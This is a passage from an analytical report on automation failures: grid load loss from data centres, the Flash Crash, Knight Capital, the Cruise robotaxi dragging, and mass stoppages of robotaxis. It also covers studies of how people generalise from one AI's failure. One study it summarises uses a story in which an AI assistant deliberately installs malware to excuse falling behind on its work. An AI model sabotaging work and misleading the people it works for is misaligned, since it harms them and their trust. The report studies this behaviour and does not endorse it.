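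Such dips are routine on a power grid, and most household appliances keep running through them. Data centres switch to batteries when the voltage falls, and normally return to grid power a moment later. But many of these backup systems also count the dips. After three within a minute, they treat the grid as unreliable and switch the building to its own power until someone reconnects it by hand.

About 60 data centres reacted in this way at almost the same time, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Each data centre's controls worked as designed. The danger came from so many similar controls responding to the same signal, and no single data centre's records could have shown that.

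The grid's own measurements revealed the drop in demand. When demand suddenly falls, generators briefly produce too much power, so the frequency and voltage rise. The frequency reached 60.047 hertz, and the voltage in the area rose to about 7% above normal before grid operators lowered it by switching off voltage-supporting equipment. The instruments could show how much demand had gone and when, but to find out why, NERC needed to know how the data centres had set their backup systems.

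AI was involved in this event as a source of electrical load. Data centres run AI models along with many other kinds of computing, and demand for AI is a large reason for their rapid growth. No AI system made the decision to disconnect them. The event is good evidence that the growth of AI puts new strains on the grid, but not of how AI systems behave when they control something. Counting it as an AI failure would be inaccurate, and false labels of this kind make later alarms less informative. It is a separate question whether NERC's reporting forms and cause codes would have identified an AI decision if there had been one.

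The grid survived easily, but NERC treated the event as a warning. Engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but much less for an equally large and sudden loss of demand. If a bigger group of data centres disconnected at once, the voltage or frequency could rise high enough to make generators disconnect too, which could turn a surplus of power into a shortage. NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and published its review of the event in January 2025. NERC urged utilities to find out how data centres respond to voltage dips and to include that behaviour in their grid models.

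In September 2025 NERC issued a formal alert with recommendations for the companies that plan and run the grid. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, which set out "essential actions" for studying, connecting and monitoring large computing loads. Companies that receive a Level 3 alert must report to NERC on what they have done. But the alert does not have the force of a mandatory standard, so declining an action does not itself violate one.

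NERC also had little direct authority over data centres. Its mandatory standards apply only to organisations on its register of owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, and data-centre companies were not on it at the time of the disconnection. NERC's alerts therefore went to the utilities, which could ask data centres to change their backup settings or make the changed settings a condition of connecting new ones.

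## Automated trading failures and the records they led to

On 6 May 2010, in what traders call the Flash Crash, automated systems on American financial markets turned a manageable disturbance into a sudden shock by reacting to the same signals, as the Virginia data centres did when they disconnected together fourteen years later. In 2012 a software error nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a large trading firm. Most of the programs in both cases followed fixed rules written by people, and were simpler than today's narrow machine-learning systems. Partly because of these failures, finance now has unusually detailed rules for recording what automated systems do.

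### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day, largely because investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. At 14:32 New York time the asset manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its large shareholdings against further falls. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

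It gave the job to a program with a simple rule. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program entered sell orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume on an ordinary day means there are plenty of buyers, so the rule is a reasonable way to avoid flooding the market.

Many of the first buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs usually hold a position only briefly. By 14:41 these programs had bought about as much as they were set up to hold and were selling it on, often to one another. Each resale added to the trading volume, so Waddell & Reed's program sold faster. If each contract it sold changed hands k times, and nothing else altered, volume would settle at:

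volume = ordinary volume ÷ (1 − 0.09k)

With k at 1, volume is about 10% above normal. With k at 6, volume more than doubles, and so does the program's rate of selling. If k is much above 11, volume grows without limit. The real market was far more complicated, but the formula shows how a rule that looks cautious can speed up its own selling. In the previous 12 months, Waddell & Reed had made a sale at least as large, using staff and programs that, unlike this one, took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

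The E-mini fell about 3% between 14:41 and 14:44. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 15 seconds from 14:45:13, high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7%. By then the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market were worth less than 1% of what they had been that morning.

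At 14:45:28 the futures exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover even though Waddell & Reed's program was still selling.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted because many firms' programs had shut off automatically when prices looked wrong. Some sell orders were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices such as one cent that dealers post without expecting anyone to trade at them. The Dow Jones index of leading shares reached its low at about 14:47, nearly 1,000 points down on the day. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by 15:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

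### Five years of explanations

One early theory was that somebody had mistyped an order for Procter & Gamble shares. The times of the trades ruled that out, because the shares plunged only after the E-mini had fallen a long way. Daly recalls in *The Telltale Trade* that almost everyone blamed high-frequency traders in the stock market.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. They issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after 12 days and their final report on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that the preliminary work alone covered 19 billion traded shares and the best prices for more than 7,800 securities in each millisecond. No single record followed an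 order across all the exchanges, so investigators had to assemble the sequence of events from separate sources.

The final report blamed one firm's large sale for setting off a cascade of high-frequency selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010). CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the sale was a genuine hedge and that its own safeguards had worked as designed. The sale made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and more than half of it went through while prices were rising. These are good reasons to doubt that the sale could have caused the crash by itself, but it may still have contributed, since the rest of it went through as buyers were disappearing.

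Academic studies complicated the explanation of the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied the E-mini trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. This suggests that the programs traded as usual, in conditions where doing so was harmful. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that trading had become dangerously one-sided at least an hour before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied that the measure behind this claim had peaked only after the crash.

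In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader of E-minis, with fraud and manipulation, and the authorities said he had contributed to the crash. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them away whenever the price came close. Other traders saw heavy selling pressure from orders that Sarao never meant to have filled, a practice known as spoofing. The program ran for more than two hours on 6 May, the day of the crash, and at times its orders made up over a fifth of the sell orders visible in that market.

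Sarao switched off his trading program at about 14:40, just before the steepest fall, and had used it on other days without a crash. His 2016 guilty plea to wire fraud and spoofing established that he meant to deceive people, but not how much he contributed to the crash. The final report of 2010 had not mentioned him. The futures exchange's records had contained his cancelled orders all along, so in his case the problem was what investigators looked for rather than a lack of records.

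### Knight Capital's old code

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange introduced a new way of handling small investors' orders. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had updated its router for the change. A router takes a customer's "parent" order and sends smaller "child" orders to the market until it has filled the parent.

Knight's programmers reused a flag, a marker in each order that selects which code will handle it. It had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight later moved the feature that counted child orders to another part of the software and never retested Power Peg, according to Feldman in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the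 router's eight servers, and nobody checked.

When trading opened, seven of Knight's servers read the flag correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records that 212 small customer orders turned into more than four million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. It needed rescue money from investors within days and merged with a rival the next year.

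Knight had no effective way to stop this. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades were piling up, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Working in a hurry and without a written procedure, staff made the understandable mistake of suspecting the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which increased the loss.

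Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight had sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them, much as FirstEnergy's automatic pages never reached its control room. Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost about $7.5 million. It fixed that problem, but the SEC found that it had not considered whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons.

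### Stopping bad orders

Regulators first responded to the Flash Crash with trading halts. Since 2013 a system called limit up–limit down has kept each stock within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Nobody has to work out the cause first, which helps when a crash takes only minutes. But halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of them, and traders struggled to price funds that held halted shares. A firm like Knight could also still lose large sums on trades within the bands.

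Controls at the broker suit Knight's kind of failure better. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have checks that catch erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders over preset credit and capital limits, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. The SEC had proposed the rule before the Flash Crash, and it had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

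In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity for exchanges, clearing houses and some other central institutions. It requires them to test their systems, keep records, tell the SEC promptly about significant failures and follow up with a written notice within 24 hours. The regulation does not cover brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

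### The Consolidated Audit Trail

None of these measures would have made the Flash Crash much quicker to reconstruct. To speed up such work, the SEC proposed a single record of every order in American shares and options, now called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, calls the Flash Crash the impetus for it. The SEC published its proposal only 20 days after the crash, so staff had probably started work earlier, but the crash made the need obvious.

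Brokers and exchanges report each step in an order's life, including changes, rerouting and cancellation, and a central system links the reports into one history. The older system that regulators use to request data from brokers covers only completed trades, so it cannot show spoofing, which consists mostly of cancelled orders. The audit trail does not cover futures. It would have captured the disorderly trading in individual shares on 6 May 2010, but not Waddell & Reed's sale of E-mini futures or Sarao's orders. Investigators would still need the futures exchange's own records for those.

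The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges, which had to build the system jointly although they compete with one another, replaced their first contractor in 2019 and reported the trail complete in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives the costs:

| | Annual cost |
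|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| Initial budget for 2025 | More than $248 million |
| Budget for 2026 | About $156 million |

Much of the overrun came from trading volume. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events. If records and events are roughly equivalent, the cost per million fell from about $3.80 in the estimate to about $1.60 in the 2025 budget.

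The courts have so far objected to how the SEC pays for the trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement but left the system in place, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reported. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that splits the trail's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities promptly challenged the replacement too.

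Other opponents want the court to go further. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in a brief supporting the challenge that Congress never clearly authorised the trail and that the trail lets officials search investors' records without suspicion. The SEC has partly met the privacy objection. Since January 2026 the trail no longer has to hold customers' names and addresses, but regulators can still follow one customer's trades through a code and ask the broker who the customer is.

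On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, run the trail itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that firms would keep submitting substantially the same information. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in August that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027. Public money would end the argument over which firms pay, but it would make the trail depend on Congress's budget decisions.

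The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). That precision would have helped the investigators who lined up grid records by hand after the 2003 blackout, but it is fairly loose for share trading. A fast program can send many orders in 50 milliseconds, so two firms' records may not show which of them acted first. The European Union holds high-frequency traders to 100 microseconds, a limit 500 times tighter.

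### Naming the algorithm

Since January 2018, European rules known as MiFID II have required firms to identify the person or algorithm that decided on a trade and the one that carried it out. Each algorithm has its own code, which the firm must use consistently and never give to another algorithm. Exchanges keep these codes in their order records. The American audit trail does not require a separate identifier for every algorithm. Under the European rules, firms that trade by algorithm must also maintain a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

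With such codes, an investigator can separate one program's orders from the firm's other orders that day and see whether a person or a program made the decision. But the firm assigns the codes, so they reflect what the firm believes it is running. Knight thought all eight servers had the new software, so its reports would probably have listed the new software's code even for orders from the eighth server, which was running Power Peg. To catch that error, someone would need to check the software installed on each machine. An AI agent would need a fuller record, because the same model can behave very differently under different instructions.

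### Trading, or automation in general?

Almost everything that followed these two failures applied only to financial markets. That is weak evidence about what people believed, because the SEC has no authority to write rules for water plants. The behavior of trading firms is stronger evidence. They accepted halts and order checks and kept automating. The audit trail's volume grew by 41% between 2022 and 2024 alone. That growth would be hard to explain if the failures had convinced the industry that fast automated trading was too dangerous.

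The philosopher Nick Bostrom did draw wider conclusions in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of advanced AI. He used the Flash Crash as an example of a program that keeps following a sensible instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, and he pointed out that trading had to be stopped automatically because no person could have reacted in time. Both points apply well beyond trading, for example to pump controllers. But Bostrom was already worried about AI, and utility regulators do not seem to have taken up the comparison. Although NERC's rule that grid operators' alarm systems must warn when they fail took effect eight years after the Flash Crash, it came out of the electricity industry's own blackout.

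## Driverless-car failures

Unlike the trading programs of 2010 and 2012, which mostly followed fixed rules, driverless cars rely on narrow machine-learning models to recognise their surroundings and predict how things around them will move. Their failures are better recorded than those of machine-learning systems in any other public service, because the cars store what their cameras and other sensors detect, and because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report many of their crashes since 2021.

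### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a junction against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her, slowing only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour. It ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

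Much of the public record comes from a report that Cruise and GM commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and that Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The report's technical analysis, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, explains why the taxi moved again. After a collision, the software either made an emergency stop or pulled over out of traffic, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. The woman was on the ground, mostly hidden from the laser sensors, so the software lost track of her and wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. As a result, it chose to pull over.

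The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The taxi reached 7.7 miles an hour and stopped for good only when one rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the software detected a fault. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software picked them up briefly but never identified them as part of a person.

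Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have found out what the car had struck before driving on. The police held the Nissan's driver most at fault for the collision, but errors in the taxi's own software and map caused the dragging.

### What Cruise told regulators

Early news reports blamed the taxi alone, partly because the fire department's announcement left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct these reports, and the company showed journalists a clip that ended before the taxi hit the woman. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. Those giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video from the taxi's cameras and let it "speak for itself".

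The plan worked in only one of that day's meetings. When Cruise briefed NHTSA, the internet connection was poor, and the employee showing the video paused it at the moment of impact and never restarted it. Officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, did not remember seeing the full video. All but one of the Cruise employees there said Cruise had played it, and a forensic check of the computer was inconclusive. The video ran smoothly for the city's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the second movement and asked about it.

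Cruise's written reports were also incomplete. NHTSA required them to cover what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left them to a paralegal, whose first report, filed the day after the accident, omitted the dragging. A week later, Cruise stated in a second report that there was nothing new. It added the dragging only in November, after GM pressed it to do so.

By then Cruise had lost its permits. The California DMV suspended them on 24 October, partly because of how the taxi had behaved and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement, which the DMV learned about from another agency. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. The state's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services, then suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, KQED reported.

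Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead them. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the officials. Ten months later, in a deal with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. An inquiry commissioned by the company under investigation can be detailed and useful, as this one was, but still too generous about motives.

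The prosecutors' deal included a $500,000 fine, and NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million. In the utilities commission's case, Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and had offered $75,000. Cruise and the commission settled on $112,500. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial next to the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the service, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

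### A reporting rule that ignores fault

Cruise's reports to NHTSA were inadequate, but the Standing General Order required Cruise to file them. That requirement depends on whether automation was in use, not on who caused the crash.

The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers driverless systems and also "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and brake but needs a human to pay constant attention. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash was serious enough. It has five days from learning of a crash in which:

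- someone died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car;
- an airbag inflated; or
- a vehicle had to be towed away (for driverless systems only).

For driverless systems, companies must also report many crashes that only damaged property, by the 15th of the following month. An allegation is enough to trigger the reporting requirement, so a company that reads about a crash in a newspaper can't wait until it has verified the story. Penalties can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

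A rule based on cause would work differently in cases like these:

| Crash | Rule based on cause | Rule based on use |
|---|---|---|
| A human driver knocks a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi, which hits her | Company can argue that the other driver caused it | Report within five days |
| Driver assistance switches off ten seconds before a crash that inflates an airbag | Company can argue that the human was driving | Report within five days |
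| A car runs into the back of a driverless taxi waiting at a red light, and its driver goes to hospital | No report | Report within five days |

In the first two cases, a rule based on cause would let the company decide a disputed question in its own favour before anyone outside had seen the evidence. On the night of the accident, Cruise's executives were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan's driver was to blame, and they could have sincerely convinced themselves that there was nothing to report. It is much easier to establish whether the software was switched on, normally from the car's own records.

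NHTSA says in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it defined "crash" broadly and objectively to limit subjective judgements by companies. It keeps the 30-second window to allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control.

The third case in the table shows the drawback of this approach. The order collects many crashes that automation did nothing to cause, so a report is evidence only that automation was present. Counting every report as an AI failure would mislabel many of these crashes.

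The order also can't make a company describe a crash honestly. Cruise filed on time but left out the most important fact. Even so, NHTSA could compare Cruise's written account with the video, and it opened an investigation two weeks after the accident.

### The 2025 changes and the gaps in the data

The amended order took effect in June 2025 and was meant to reduce paperwork. NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It dropped compulsory updates when there was nothing new to add, and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. A driverless-car company no longer has to report a minor crash if another vehicle hit its car and the likely damage is $1,000 or less. NHTSA estimates that the reporting burden fell from about 31,000 hours a year to 19,000.

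The longer deadline seems harmless. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging before they filed the first report, so a lack of time was not the problem.

The data have more serious weaknesses, most of which NHTSA lists in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Driverless taxis send detailed records to their operators, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some transmit very little. Their manufacturers may not hear of a crash unless the owner complains, and the complaint may not mention that the system was on. A company can therefore look more dangerous than another because it has better records.

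Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, so nobody can work out a crash rate from these data alone. For example, a firm with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has five times as many crashes as a firm with 20 in two million miles, but only one-fifth the crash rate. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep parts of the written narrative confidential, which is where a reader would look for what the software did.

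Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted NHTSA to verify reports independently. NHTSA replied that verification would delay the reports, and that it already checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies have missed. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, and it can demand mileage and other details once it investigates. That is a fair defence for a regulator with such powers, but it is little help to an insurer or forecaster who has only the public data.

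NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra burden. A company may have to report a driverless car that stops in the road if the car allegedly contributes to another vehicle's crash. But if there is no crash, the company doesn't have to report the stop to NHTSA, however much trouble it causes.

### Cars that stopped together

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and put out traffic lights at major junctions. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, stopped in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon (Mission Local, 2025).

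Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car occasionally sends a request for a person at the company to confirm that its choice is safe. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. In an invented example, 50 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 100 a minute. If a blackout raises the number of requests from 40 a minute to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and the next car to stop will wait ten minutes for an answer. Requesting human help is a sensible precaution when one car is uncertain, but it fails when the same event makes a whole fleet uncertain. The same could happen at a utility whose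 AI agents need an engineer's approval, because a storm might make them all request it at once.

Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It later announced a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. That should reduce unnecessary requests to staff. Stanford CIS pointed out that some of the stalled taxis were also blocking one another. Staff who help each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

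California's regulators looked into the stoppage but let Waymo keep operating. A state law that took effect in July 2026 allows emergency officials to order driverless cars out of an area. That power would have been useful during the blackout, but the blackout can't have prompted the law, because the legislature had already passed it in 2024.

A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the road. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating its cause. Caixin Global (2026) reported that some passengers were stranded on an expressway and that there were minor collisions but no injuries.

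Baidu had made no public statement when Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* appeared, but an automated message inside one car mentioned a "network issue". A professor quoted in the article thought a communications breakdown was more likely than separate faults in so many cars. If so, the driving models may have worked properly, and the engineers may even have designed the cars to stop when they lost contact.

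### How far the lessons spread

After the Cruise accident, regulators changed their assessment of Cruise. The DMV suspended Cruise, while Waymo, the only other firm with permission to run driverless taxis in San Francisco, kept operating. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated San Francisco's call, first made before the accident, to reverse the expansion of driverless cars in general. In March 2024 the utilities commission instead allowed Waymo to expand into Los Angeles.

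Singling out Cruise for concealing the dragging was reasonable. But other companies' cars might have had a similar technical fault, since every driverless car has to decide what to do after hitting something. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct its own software. The disclosure scandal probably made it easier to see the whole affair as one company's misconduct.

Polls show no jump in public fear either. AAA, the American motoring association, found that 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024, a few months after the accident. These polls were national and did not ask about Cruise, so they could easily have missed a change of opinion in San Francisco. They also measure how people generalise from one AI's failure less precisely than psychologists' experiments do.

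By 2026 US regulators seemed to be responding to driverless cars as a group. In July the head of NHTSA told the industry to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, as Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported. Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) reported that cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, and that the agency wanted solutions by the end of the month. A week later Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described federal work on new rules for how driverless cars behave on the road. This response apparently required many small incidents at several companies, but not a disaster.

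However, the federal government was not turning against the technology. NHTSA also proposed adapting its brake standard to cars without pedals and withdrew a planned voluntary programme for evaluating driverless cars, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

China may have gone further. Miller (2026), in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, reports that the government stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide four weeks after the Wuhan stoppage. Miller attributes the stoppage to a failed cloud system. If both claims are true, one firm's failure quickly held back its competitors, but an article on an investment website is weak evidence for either.

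These decisions were all about cars, and the bodies that made them had little or no authority over AI in other services. The OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), however, records one of the events in a monitor that collects AI incidents from every sector. It counts the stoppage as an AI incident because robotaxis are AI systems and their stopping disrupted the city. Both reasons would hold even if the cause turned out to be an ordinary network fault.

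## Whether people generalise from one AI's failure

Regulators' decisions after the Cruise accident are a poor guide to what people believed about AI systems other than self-driving cars. Psychologists can test whether people generalise more directly, by telling them about one AI system's failure and asking what they now expect from a different system.

For infrastructure, the most important generalisation is from narrow machine-learning systems to AI agents built on frontier models. Much of the AI already in utilities is narrow, while most of the worry about an AI catastrophe concerns agents. If people apply lessons from narrow systems to agents, a string of modest failures could change views of AI risk, whether or not it should, long before an agent causes serious harm.

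### From one benefits algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people in total, with plans recorded before the data were collected. In the first study, 205 people read a news story about disability benefits in Arkansas, adapted from a real report. Half read that an algorithm had cut a disabled woman's care from 56 hours a week to 32, and the other half read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

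The difference was real but modest, at 0.36 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60% of the time. The difference was almost the same size in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (0.35) and among 202 people who had trained or worked in computing and high technology (0.34). In a later study, people who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI generalised just as much as people who scored badly.

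Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. They tested this by telling some participants that the states' algorithms were trained by different contractors and so had very little in common. The gap between algorithm and person shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap also vanished when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

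So one sentence of reassurance may be enough to stop a warning from spreading. After an outage at one utility, its neighbours could say that they use a different supplier, or that an engineer approves everything their AI does. Either statement might be true and relevant, but people in the experiments accepted such statements without being able to check them. Waymo also had people on hand to help its cars, but they could not keep up during the San Francisco blackout.

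Longoni and colleagues point out that the belief that algorithms are alike is "not necessarily grounded in practice", because government agencies buy their systems from different companies or build their own. That is fair for benefits software but less so for AI agents, since two products from different suppliers may run on the same frontier model. Generalising from one system's failure could therefore mislead people less with AI agents than with benefits software.

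People's expectations also depend on whether a story attributes an error to an algorithm or a company. In a further study of 299 people, participants expected another algorithm to fail (5.14) more than they expected another company to fail (4.21) after reading about the same kind of error. An outage that newspapers report as a company's blunder may therefore change expectations of AI less than the same outage reported as an algorithm's mistake.

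Everyone in these studies read about a failure. Without a comparison group that did not, the studies cannot show how much the story changed people's views, and some of the gap may reflect what people already thought of algorithms. General distrust can't be the whole explanation, because it should have persisted despite the note about different contractors. The second algorithm also did much the same work as the first, so the results are good evidence that people would generalise from one demand-forecasting model to another, but they do not show what people would conclude about an agent.

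### From one assistant to all AIs

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested a broader generalisation and included a comparison group. Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software and continued working. Participants then rated how likely various agents were to behave immorally, again from 1 to 7.

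| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first study, with 720 people, one bad assistant damaged the reputation of assistants of both kinds. The damage was somewhat greater for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Manoli and colleagues see this as in tension with the work on benefits algorithms. Judging by that p-value, the tension looks mild, since the difference is in the same direction.

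The second study, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. Sabotage by an AI made participants think worse of all AIs, while sabotage by a human barely changed their view of humanity. The "double standard" is this difference in how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans in general to behave immorally.

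It might be reasonable to generalise more from one AI's failure than from one person's. Someone who knows of ten AIs, one of them bad, and hears about another bad one should raise the observed rate from 10% to 18% (2 out of 11). Someone who knows a thousand people, a hundred of them bad, would raise the rate only from 10% to 10.1% after hearing about another bad person. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people have too little experience of AIs to hold settled views about them. They did not test that explanation, and the second study changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

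The larger problem in applying this to infrastructure is that Ezal, the assistant in the story, meant to do harm. People may draw much narrower conclusions from a model that drifts as conditions change, because it is not committing sabotage. The study also excluded about 18% of recruits, mostly because they failed a check on whether the assistant was an AI or a human. If people miss that in a short story written to make it clear, they could easily miss it in news coverage of a real outage.

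Research on blame gives mixed results. Manoli and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident, and another in which people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a harmful decision. But a risk assessment concerns how likely future failures are, and a person can expect the next algorithm to fail without thinking the last one deserves blame.

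How far people generalise may also depend on the kind of mistake. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments in which people judged AI by what humans find difficult, and concluded too much from its failures at tasks that are easy for a person. By that logic, an agent that deletes the wrong server would alarm people more than a model that misjudges demand in a record heatwave, even if the second failure revealed worse management.

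### What would move forecasters

Forecasters put numbers on their beliefs, so researchers can ask them in advance what would change those beliefs. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Conditional Trees*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute. They looked at the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

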